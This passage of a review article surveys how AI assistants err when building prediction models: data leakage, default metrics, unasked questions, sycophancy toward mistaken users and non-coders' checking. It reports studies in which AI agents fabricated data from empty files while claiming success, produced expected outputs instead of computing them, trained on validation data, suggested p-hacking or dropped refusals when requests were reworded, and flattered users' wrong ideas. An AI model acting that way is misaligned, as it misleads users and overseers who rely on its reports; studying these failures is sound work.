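Roth compared random splits with splits by date and found that random splits inflated the AUROC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine dates. The difference was close to zero on data without any real change over time. Fourteen datasets is a small sample, and a business with fast-changing prices or customers may see a larger effect.

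### Which kinds inflate scores most

The table brings together the average effects.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling or filling gaps before the split | about 0 | Sharma; Roth |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into training | +0.015 | Sharma |
| Selecting from many columns before the split | +0.018 to +0.019 | Roth; Sharma |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | +0.023 | Roth |
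| Target encoding before the split | +0.024 | Sharma |
| Keeping the model with the best test score | +0.040 | Roth |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | Roth |
| Using columns recorded too late | +0.07, on one dataset | Bao and colleagues |

Roth points out that textbooks give the most attention to scaling, which matters least. Choosing a model by its test score, a mistake that long chats make more likely, does far more harm in files of ordinary size. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, so a gain from changing it is almost pure luck. Roth found that this gain disappeared once files reached about 5,000 rows.

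Columns recorded too late are probably the most dangerous mistake, though the figure in the table comes from a single dataset. The other mistakes leak a little information about the test rows, but a column filled in because of the outcome can reveal that outcome completely.

### A stroke file with planted errors

Detjen and colleagues prepared a file containing two such columns for their study of beginners. They started from a public dataset of 5,110 people, 249 of whom had had a stroke, and then made these changes:

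- They added a column for survival three months after the stroke. It contains a 0 or a 1 for every stroke patient and is blank for everyone else.
- They deleted the body-mass index (BMI) of 200 stroke patients. Where people without a stroke had no BMI, they filled in a plausible one.
- They appended exact copies of 100 rows.
- They added age bands next to the exact ages, and number codes next to the types of employment.

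A decision tree can reach a perfect AUROC of 1.0 just by checking whether the survival column is blank. A score that high would at least make many people suspicious.

The BMI column gives a more believable result. After the changes, only stroke patients have a blank BMI, so a model can predict a stroke whenever BMI is blank without learning anything about strokes. This model finds at least 200 of the 249 strokes and raises no false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 99%. Its AUROC is about 0.90, because it ranks a random stroke patient above a random person without a stroke 80% of the time and ties them otherwise.

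None of the usual ways of handling blanks fixes this:

| What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves the blanks for XGBoost to handle | The model learns that a blank means a stroke |
| Adds a column recording whether BMI was missing | The model learns the same thing from the new column |
| Fills every blank with the median | At least 200 stroke patients now have exactly the same BMI, which a tree can pick out |
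| Deletes the rows with blanks | At most 49 of the 249 strokes remain |

The second option is normally good practice, as in the earlier example of missing blood tests, but here it makes the leak easier for the model to use. Someone has to ask why the values are missing, and if nobody knows, the safest choice is to leave BMI out.

In a clinic, a nurse would measure nearly everyone's height and weight, so few BMI values would be blank. Among the people in the file with a recorded BMI, only about 1% had a stroke, compared with 4.9% overall. The model would therefore give nearly all new patients a very low risk. It might also flag someone the nurse could not weigh, perhaps because they use a wheelchair. A model that relied on the survival column would clear every patient, because that column is blank for anyone who hasn't had a stroke. In the task that Detjen and colleagues wrote to go with the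 file, the physician says that missed cases are worse than false alarms.

The copied rows do less damage. With a random 80/20 split, about 32 of the 100 pairs would have one copy on each side.

### How often assistants use leaking columns

Bao and colleagues gave AI agents artificial hospital records and asked them to build a model that predicts death in hospital with the highest possible AUROC. The columns included length of stay, procedures and complications that developed after admission. One version of the prompt did not specify when the hospital would make the prediction. Another instructed the agent to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used a leaking column.

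| Model | Prediction time not given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in a chat | no leak | no leak |

The two newer programmatic agents followed the instruction every time, but without it they did no better than the old ones. Zero leaks in ten runs would still be consistent with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. The Claude result comes from a chat run and isn't directly comparable. The full logs of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 runs no longer exist.

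A simple program with no language model chose the same leaking columns by repeatedly adding whichever column most improved the score. Maximising a score therefore seems enough to cause the problem. A chat user who types "predict which patients will die, as accurately as possible" is asking for much the same thing, and probably won't think to mention when the prediction will be made.

The experiment recorded which columns the agents used, but not whether they warned anyone. The closest evidence on unprompted warnings comes from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed how long eye patients kept their sight. The standard method assumes that each factor's effect stays constant over time, but several factors in these data violated that assumption. Claude did not test the assumption in any of the original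 runs and mentioned it in its plan in only one. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, a check for overlapping variables ran successfully in 17 of 18 runs.

### Experts make the same mistakes

In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a survey of leakage in research that uses machine learning. According to Roth, they found 294 papers across 17 fields whose results leakage had invalidated, and their updated list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. Samsonau gives the original count as 329. The survey collects known cases, so it does not show what share of all papers is affected.

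Reviews of single fields do report the share of studies affected. Ramadan and colleagues looked at 92 frequently cited studies that predicted an event during a hospital stay, and found that 37 of them (40%) had used diagnostic codes from the same stay. The documentation for the databases warns against this. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models and computer security.

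Experts wrote, reviewed and published these studies. Assistants learned to write modelling code partly from public code and papers, so they probably sometimes repeat the same errors.

### The wrong target or the wrong rows

A model can predict the target very well and still answer the wrong question. Suppose a hospital wants to prevent avoidable returns, but its "returned within 30 days" column also counts planned chemotherapy sessions. Planned returns are the easiest to predict, so the model gets a high AUROC by finding cancer patients whose next appointment is already booked. The stroke file has a similar problem, because it records who has had a stroke, but the physician wants to know who will have one. Some people may have quit smoking because of their stroke, which would make "formerly smoked" partly a result of the stroke.

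Newer models seem to make some of these mistakes less often. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorted wrong answers by the first mistake in each. Misread questions and badly chosen variables became less common as models improved, but unsuitable methods remained a problem and accounted for 37.7% of the errors on prediction tasks. *DSAEval* (2026) classified errors by data-science agents and attributed 39.2% to misunderstanding the data, 35.3% to statistical reasoning and 19.5% to training, validation or the choice of metric. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often an analysis goes wrong.

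Assistants can also easily get the boundary of a group wrong. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude the aims of the eye study and let it plan the analysis, all six runs in two of its three modes left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. The code had used a strict inequality, as when "more than 70" is written instead of "at least 70". The estimated median time to good vision was almost identical to that in the other runs, so the main result didn't reveal the error. A user who checked the answer by repeating the request in a new chat would have got the same mistake.

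One run in the third mode wrongly split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised its concordance, a version of AUROC for the time until an event, from 0.749 to 0.867, so someone comparing the runs by score would have picked the faulty one.

### A metric that hides the costly error

The oesophageal model that missed more than half of the cancers had an accuracy of 98.5%, and nothing in its code was broken. Choosing a metric involves judging which errors matter, and with a default metric the user isn't asked to make that judgement.

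The same is true of a default threshold. If p is a patient's probability of having the disease, flagging the patient is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This means that the threshold should be

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed stroke is nine times as bad as a needless check-up, the threshold for flagging a patient should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The common default of 0.5 is right only when both errors are equally bad. The formula also requires accurate probabilities, and a model can rank patients well while giving probabilities that are much too high or too low.

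Roth found that the best model depended on the choice of metric for 31% of datasets. Margins of error can also be wrong. When 95% intervals were calculated from cross-validation in one common way, they contained the true value only about 55% of the time, because the calculation treats the folds as independent although they share most of their training rows.

Deliberately selective reporting seems to be less of a problem. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven language models. None hid unfavourable metrics in 21 runs designed to provoke it, and none misused the test set in another 21.

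### A sample unlike the people the model will serve

A bank's loan records show who repaid, but only among applicants the bank approved. A model trained on these records may be accurate for similar applicants and unreliable for the kind the bank used to reject. Splitting the records into training and test sets can't reveal this, because neither set includes rejected applicants.

An average can also hide differences within the sample. Bao and colleagues analysed 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.925 overall but 0.866 at the worst hospital. They also cite their separate study of readmissions, in which a model had an AUROC of 0.889 at one hospital but 0.478, slightly worse than guessing, for patients with one diagnosis code.

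A model can still perform well on patients unlike those it was trained on. When Bao and colleagues held out each of the 12 hospitals in turn, the model had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96 for patients whose codes were not in its training data. The only way to know whether a model will work for a new group is to test it on that group, which requires outcomes that a user with one spreadsheet may not have.

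### Reading feature importance as cause

*SleuthBench* (2026) builds on a well-known example in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, probably because doctors sent them to intensive care sooner and treated them more aggressively. A model that predicts a low risk for these patients is accurate as long as they keep getting that treatment. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, they would lose the treatment that probably kept their risk low.

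An assistant can notice a problem in the data and still fail to correct for it. Yang and colleagues gave models sales data from shops that set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. Strong sales therefore led to more advertising, whether or not the advertising worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a comment in its code about a way to deal with this, then used a simpler method and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Across three scenarios of this type, human reviewers found problems in 11 of 21 runs and rated four as outright failures.

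### Made-up data and results

The most serious silent error occurs when a file is empty or a step fails and the assistant invents a replacement. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on files that had column headings but no data. The correct response was to stop and explain why, but all seven generated artificial data. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file of sensor readings, named four machines that did not exist in the data, and recommended a maintenance schedule for them.

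The models differed mainly in whether they disclosed the substitution. The table counts outright failures, which reviewers distinguished from work that was merely flawed.

| Model | Missing data (3 runs) | Cause and effect (3 runs) | All scenarios (33 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
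| GLM 5 Pro | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Kimi 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Every scenario was designed to have no honest way to finish the task, so these rates are much higher than a user should expect with a normal file. Three runs per category are too few to rank the models, and all seven have newer successors. Removing the pressure to complete the task from the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data just as often.

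Ordinary technical problems can trigger the same behaviour. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the data file was in a slightly different place from the one given in the prompt. Instead of looking for it, one agent created 50 fictional employees and put enough people from under-represented groups in leadership to meet its target. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a GPT-5 agent whose data file was missing from the web. The agent downloaded the code of a Google search page, split it into rows and columns, and recorded that it had fetched the data successfully.

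Slow or failing code is another trigger. *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, reports that some agents wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or long running times, and then produced the expected output from a ready-made formula. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that the AI Scientist v2 system often replaced the full dataset with a smaller or artificial one, and sometimes didn't mention this in the finished paper. A chat assistant could face a similar problem when its sandbox limits running time.

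An assistant can also blame the user's file for an error in its own code. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which the assistant wrote code for columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", although the file had only a single timestamp. When the code failed, the assistant told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly and that the columns existed.

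A note that data are made up helps only if the user sees it. When *GenoMAS* (2025), a system for analysing genetic data, could not read the patient information in two of its datasets, it randomly labelled 40% of the samples as diseased and gave the patients random ages between 40 and 80. It recorded in its notes that the clinical data were synthetic, but in a chat product that hides the code and shows a finished chart, the user could easily miss such a note.

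## How does the assistant respond when the user is vague or mistaken?

Assistants fill gaps in a user's request as well as gaps in the file. Suppose a gym manager uploads a membership file and types "Predict which customers will leave". The manager hasn't specified how far ahead to predict, what each kind of error would cost the gym, or how the predictions will be used, and the file probably doesn't contain this information either.

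If 20 of a gym's 1,000 members cancel in a typical month and 200 in a typical year, the cancellation rate to predict could be 2% or 20%, depending on whether the model looks a month or a year ahead. A one-year model also has to learn from data on members from at least a year ago, because nobody knows yet whether current members will cancel within the next year. The assistant can't set a sensible decision threshold without knowing what it would cost the gym to give a needless discount or to miss a member who is about to leave.

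The intended use can change the task. A manager who wants to send out discounts needs to find members whom a discount would persuade to stay. A list of members who are likely to cancel will include some whom a discount wouldn't keep, such as people moving to another city. If the manager instead wants to forecast next year's income, they need probabilities that add up to the right number of cancellations, and they don't need a threshold.

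### Asking, assuming or guessing in silence

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation most closely, by making the target unclear in 51 prediction tasks. One task originally asked for a prediction of "count", the number of bikes rented. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an artificial column, "val_2", designed to be about as easy to predict, and asked the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the file reliably shows which column the user means, so the agent should ask, or at least mention the problem.

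In one version of the test, the agents could not ask questions. They could flag the ambiguity in their answers, but did so at most 4% of the time. In another version, each agent could ask one question before it started modelling, and a language model that had been given the intended target answered truthfully. The table shows how often each agent predicted the wrong column.

| Model | No way to ask | One question allowed |
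|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |

Someone guessing between two plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the first column of figures isn't surprising. It is more worrying that the user receives a working model and a score with no hint that the agent guessed.

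Stoisser and colleagues also removed the evaluation metric from 61 other tasks. Between 16% and 62% of runs then failed without warning, depending on the model. Some agents optimised the wrong measure, and others submitted a constant or a copied baseline. In the pizza competition, which scores entries by AUROC, one agent submitted yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities.

The agents were also poor at judging when a question was necessary. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well with unclear targets, asking in 94% of those tasks and in none where the target was clear. But under the same instruction, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric. When encouraged to ask, the agents also asked about tasks that were clear. In the clear versions of the target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

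These models all have successors, and few real files have column names as uninformative as "val_1" and "val_2". A request that doesn't name a metric is much more realistic, since people who don't know what AUROC is are unlikely to ask for it.

Agents that search the web and write reports behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions in three benchmarks. When all the important details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs and stated an assumption in 8% to 33%. In the remaining 55% to 74%, it did not acknowledge that anything was missing. When only the scope, such as the period or population, was missing, it asked in fewer than 2% of runs.

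Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the answers. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent did not notice the omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice an omission mainly when it is severe, and those questions are harder to answer well. The main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it, and the experiment had no user who could do so.

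*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of such systems, argues for asking first because an early misunderstanding affects everything that follows. If the gym's assistant picks the wrong time horizon, the cleaning, tuning and testing all go into a model the manager can't use. The survey adds that good questions can teach users to make more precise requests.

On the other hand, a first model often takes only minutes to build, and a beginner may not be able to answer a question about metrics. Seeing an unsatisfactory answer also helps people work out what they want. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had rewritten a question after an unsatisfactory answer, and 176 of the new versions added information.

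A sensible rule is for the assistant to ask a question when the answer would change the target or the decision and isn't in the file, and otherwise to state a default and proceed. For the gym, it would ask about the time horizon but choose the number of cross-validation folds itself. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that combines the two approaches by suggesting a precise meaning and asking the user to confirm it, such as replacing "adults" with people aged 18 and over. The gym's assistant could likewise propose defining a leaver as anyone who cancels within 90 days, and ask whether it is worse to miss a leaver or to give a discount to someone who would have stayed. The manager can answer both questions without knowing any statistics.

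OpenAI's published rules leave much of this to the model's judgement. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the headings of the 2025 version. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals (OpenAI, 2025). The agents in *Ambig-DS* were bad at identifying such actions.

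### An experiment with an agreeable chatbot

Users can also be specific but wrong, and an assistant may agree with them anyway, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects beginners in machine learning.

They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basic concepts but were not experts. Each student tried to improve two faulty models, a random forest that identified people with high incomes and a logistic regression that identified good wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each:

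| Income model | Wine model |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many low earners as high earners, with no correction | Columns on very different scales |
| Trees with no limit on their complexity | Too much regularisation |
| Rows not shuffled before the split | A slight class imbalance (55 to 45) |
| Categories not properly converted to numbers | Extreme outliers in the training data |

Regularisation keeps a logistic regression's weights small to prevent overfitting. In scikit-learn, a setting called C controls it, and a lower C means smaller weights. The wine model used the default of 1, which was too strict for these data and left the model too simple to capture the patterns, a problem called underfitting. To fix this, the researchers rescaled the columns and raised C to 100. Rescaling mattered because the sulphur dioxide figures were about a million times larger than the acidity figures, so acidity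 needed a huge weight to have any influence, which regularisation penalises.

A beginner who has learned that a poor test score means overfitting may ask how to add more regularisation. If the model is actually underfitting, adding regularisation by lowering C (the inverse of regularisation strength) would make the problem worse. A helpful chatbot would point this out rather than sycophantically praise the idea and write the code.

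Bo and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate language model with access to the solutions inferred the student's beliefs and misconceptions and gave the chatbot a list of them. The researchers instructed the agreeable chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. The other chatbot received the list without those instructions and tended to correct the mistakes.

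Each student used one chatbot for the first task and the other for the second, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing. Before each chat, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the model and rated 12 statements about the task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They then spent 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot and rated the statements again.

The researchers scored each student's final model by its F1 on held-out data, scaled so that the original faulty model scores 0% and a model with all four errors fixed scores 100%.

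| | Agreeable chatbot | Correcting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in F1 | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Interactions showing over-reliance | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | no significant change | improved |

The difference in improvement was statistically significant (p = .003), and the average improvement of 4.8% with the agreeable chatbot was not distinguishable from zero. Results with that chatbot also had a standard deviation of 63 percentage points, which is possible with such a low average only if some students made their models worse.

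Over-reliance means acting on an assistant's advice when it is wrong or unhelpful. Here, a student typically asked a mistaken question, got a reply that confirmed the mistake, and then made an inappropriate change to the code. The two chatbots differed mainly in the advice they gave, since students asked mistaken questions and acted on the replies about equally often with both.

One student asked the agreeable chatbot a mistaken question about the wine model, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Correcting students didn't always work either. Another student thought the income model couldn't be overfitting because it had only six features. The correcting chatbot explained the mistake, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

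The correcting chatbot made students more confident in true statements and less confident in false ones, while the agreeable one produced no significant change. After adjustment for starting beliefs and other factors, the agreeable chatbot left students an estimated 22 points lower on the rating scale than the correcting one. The gap appeared much smaller for frequent chatbot users, but this finding is tentative because the study had only 24 students. The number of statements students judged correctly did not differ significantly, so the corrections mainly affected how sure they were.

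The researchers report that 71% of students did not notice the sycophancy. Half of all students saw no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only unrelated differences, such as formatting or tone. Students rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though they thought the correcting chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and improved the model more. Some blamed their own prompts for the agreeable chatbot's poor advice.

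Suspicion may not be enough to protect users from a chatbot's errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers to 77 people doing everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Some participants hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong information.

The modelling experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy in ordinary use. The researchers told one chatbot to agree with everything and gave the other a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which a normal assistant would have to work out for itself. They didn't include an ordinary chatbot for comparison. They also encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people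 asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. Users can use this by asking for a diagnosis before offering their own.

The participants were also young students at one university, and they had only a few minutes to get used to each chatbot. They could read at least some of the code, and they saw their model's scores on training and test data. People who can't read code might depend on the chatbot even more.

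### How agreeable are deployed assistants?

Current models seem to fall between the two chatbots. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to existing benchmark tasks, such as a claim that the problem was in a particular file. The suggestion was worded as a confident opinion rather than an order, so the agents were free to ignore it. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

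| Model | Tasks solved normally | Tasks solved with the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% |

In simulated customer-service chats, three Gemini models usually recognised the problem when reasoning privately, but even then they didn't tell the customer in 23% to 34% of cases. Adding a general warning about misleading suggestions to the instructions reduced the damage on most of the benchmarks tested, but often didn't eliminate it.

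An agent that runs code may discover that the user is wrong. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow bad suggestions about a set of software bugs, the agents still fixed 50% to 61% of the bugs because they could run tests and correct themselves. A data-analysis assistant can run code too, but a bad modelling idea may not fail any test. If a user wrongly asks for more regularisation, the code still runs, and the score drops slightly or even rises by chance.

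Users can also think correct work is wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people or documents falsely blamed an agent's correct work for a later problem. The agent had evidence supporting its work but couldn't check the accusation. The worst of the 14 models damaged the correct work in 60% of runs. A data-analysis assistant could similarly damage a sound forecast if a gym manager insists that it "must be wrong" and tells the assistant to fix it.

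Sycophancy also depends on the setting. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found more of it when models worked as agents over several steps. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. None of these figures measures advice on machine learning, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude endorses a bad modelling idea.

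OpenAI's rules clearly favour correcting users' mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The 2025 version includes the headings "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie", and OpenAI also wants its models to "give critical feedback when appropriate". But training can work against these goals. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. As Bo and colleagues recount, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so training a model on their ratings can make it more sycophantic.

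### When the user demands a higher score

A user may also ask for a level of accuracy that the data cannot support. Suppose the gym's manager wants 95% accuracy in predicting who will cancel within a year, but the useful columns only separate the members into three groups:

| Group | Members | Expected to cancel | Best prediction for everyone in the group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
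| Visits often | 600 | 30 | stay | 570 |
| Visits sometimes | 250 | 50 | stay | 200 |
| Hardly visits | 150 | 120 | cancel | 120 |

The best possible model predicts correctly for 890 of the 1,000 members, or 89%. Predicting "stay" for everyone would be correct for 80%. Switching algorithms or tuning for longer can't raise accuracy above 89%, because members who look identical in the file behave differently. In general, if p is the probability of cancelling for members with a given set of features, the highest expected accuracy is the average over all members of the larger of p and 1 − p.

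The assistant could still produce a score above 95% by testing the model on its training data, or by changing the target to cancellations within a month, for which predicting "stay" for everyone would be 98% accurate.

An honest assistant would give the 89% next to the 80% baseline and explain why more tuning won't help. It might suggest collecting new information, such as complaints or how far members live from the gym. It could also point out that phoning the 150 members who hardly visit would reach 120 of the 200 who will leave, which may be all the manager needs.

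Tests of how assistants respond to this kind of pressure have had mixed results. None of the seven models in the research-integrity experiment hid unfavourable metrics, but some of the Claude agents told to maximise validation accuracy trained on the validation data. Even honest replies can lead to an inflated score if the user keeps asking for improvements.

The most realistic evidence comes from a deployed agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that staff wanted positive results, and that in a number of sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. This is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. One user asked whether there was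 any valid reason to remove a particular date, when doing so could make the result significant. The paper cites work by Asher and colleagues showing that rewording a request in this way can get past a coding agent's refusal to p-hack.

Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion while barely affecting its calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code concluded that the data supported a hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with a prompt that favoured confirmation. The share of estimates that were statistically significant in the expected direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude had mostly changed how it judged the evidence. Half of its conclusions cited a decision rule fixed in advance with the neutral prompt, but only 2 of 20 did under pressure. A chat user who sees a model described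 as "strong" therefore has reason to check whether the score has changed or only the description.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) says that agents show some caution about p-hacking, but that their self-corrections cannot guarantee valid statistics. That caution can disappear when the user makes the desired answer clear. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce the results of published papers. With a neutral prompt, they correctly reported that some analyses could not be completed. When the researchers told them to favour results close to the published ones, both agents invented plausible results for those analyses, using numbers from the papers.

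## Can users who do not read code judge the result?

Suppose a hospital manager asks for a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. The assistant replies that it removed incomplete records, trained a random forest and reached an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out patients. The manager can't read the code but still has to decide whether to use the model. That decision involves three separate questions:

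| Question | What could be wrong in this case | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the code do what the assistant described? | It also dropped everyone whose age was "90+" | Reading the code, or comparing the data before and after each step |
| Was that the right analysis? | Patients without a blood test tend to be healthier, so removing them skews the data | Knowledge of statistics and of how the hospital works |
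| Will the model work on new patients? | Next year's patients are older, or staff fill in the form differently | Outcomes for new patients in the place where the hospital will use the model |

Someone who can program has a clear advantage only in judging whether the code matches the description. Even experts disagree about the right analysis. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) point out that analysts with the same data and the same question often reach different conclusions. Analysts also tend to overlook alternatives while concentrating on details such as tuning. A programmer may spot a leak in the code, but neither the programmer nor the manager can check the model's predictions for new patients, because this year's file does not contain next year's outcomes.

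### How professional analysts check an AI's work

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 professionals at a large software company checked analyses by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. They could read the assistant's explanation and code, and could sort and filter a table of the data at each stage. Eight of the ten tasks contained an error, and everyone had first practised on an example with a mistake.

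The analysts carried out 52 checks in total, and usually began by asking what the assistant had done. Once they noticed a possible problem, they often checked whether the data made sense. In a task to find the top-rated Nivea products, one analyst realised that the assistant had ignored a separate brand called "Nivea Men", and then filtered the original table to see which products were missing.

Analysts missed some errors. In one task, the assistant had to count how many different products customers had returned, but it added up the units instead. An analyst used the assistant's own explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the result because it matched, so the check was circular.

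In another task, the assistant counted bookings instead of flights. A software engineer with 15 years' experience was sceptical at first, but after comparing the explanation and code with the data, he or she decided the answer looked "more or less correct". A strategist who had never used Python thought 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and investigated.

Gu and colleagues don't give an overall miss rate, but they published the sequence of steps in every check. In 11 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses, the sequence includes no point where the analyst noticed an issue. This happened in 4 of 18 checks by people who were very comfortable with code and in 7 of 21 by everyone else, a gap that could easily be chance. The sequences don't record final verdicts, so 11 is only a rough guide to the number of missed errors.

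Programming background had a clearer effect on how people worked. Some software engineers went straight to the code, and one compared the task to a code review. Analysts who knew SQL, a language for querying databases, translated the Python into steps they recognised. The one participant who had never coded relied mainly on the data tables and still noticed a problem in a ranking of hotels. Others lost confidence when they couldn't follow the code. One analyst wasn't sure how the assistant had produced an intermediate table and never decided whether the analysis was correct, although it was.

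All of these tasks involved transforming data, such as by filtering, grouping or merging tables. Gu and colleagues say they did not study machine learning, which is harder to check this way. An analyst can check a count of flights against the rows in the file, but the rows don't show what a model's AUROC should be. The analysts also had a description of every column and a table for every major step, which users of a chat product often don't get.

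### Business users with no coding background

The closest evidence on people who can't code comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). The researchers asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of a fictional television company's sales. The participants read a plain-language account of each analysis, which the researchers had checked against the code. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

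Participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. When the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales, most participants didn't notice that it had ignored holidays and the time of year. Participants were better at spotting faulty steps than at noticing when steps were missing.

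One task was to choose a model for predicting sales. The AI compared linear regression with a random forest and preferred the forest because its mean squared error was lower, at about 133,936,095. This number is hard to interpret because it is in squared units, but its square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a manager could compare it with ordinary weekly sales. One marketing associate saw no obvious flaws in the method, but a chief marketing officer objected that there was nothing to back up the results and that "we're just supposed to trust" them.

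The explanation gave the proportions of data used for training (80%) and testing (20%), but not how the AI had chosen the rows. The code printed in the paper uses a scikit-learn function that shuffles the rows by default, so the model could train on later sales and be tested on earlier ones. Someone who read only the explanation couldn't have detected this, but could have asked which dates were in the test set.

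Clearer presentation helped people notice one simple flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants who saw the original version noticed this. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation had numbered steps, but only four of nine did when each step also had two technical alternatives. On four other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help people find more flaws. These groups were very small, and the analyses came from Llama 3.1, which is much weaker than today's models. Participants also couldn't ask questions or look at the data, and the analyses were about a company they didn't work for.

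### What people check in practice

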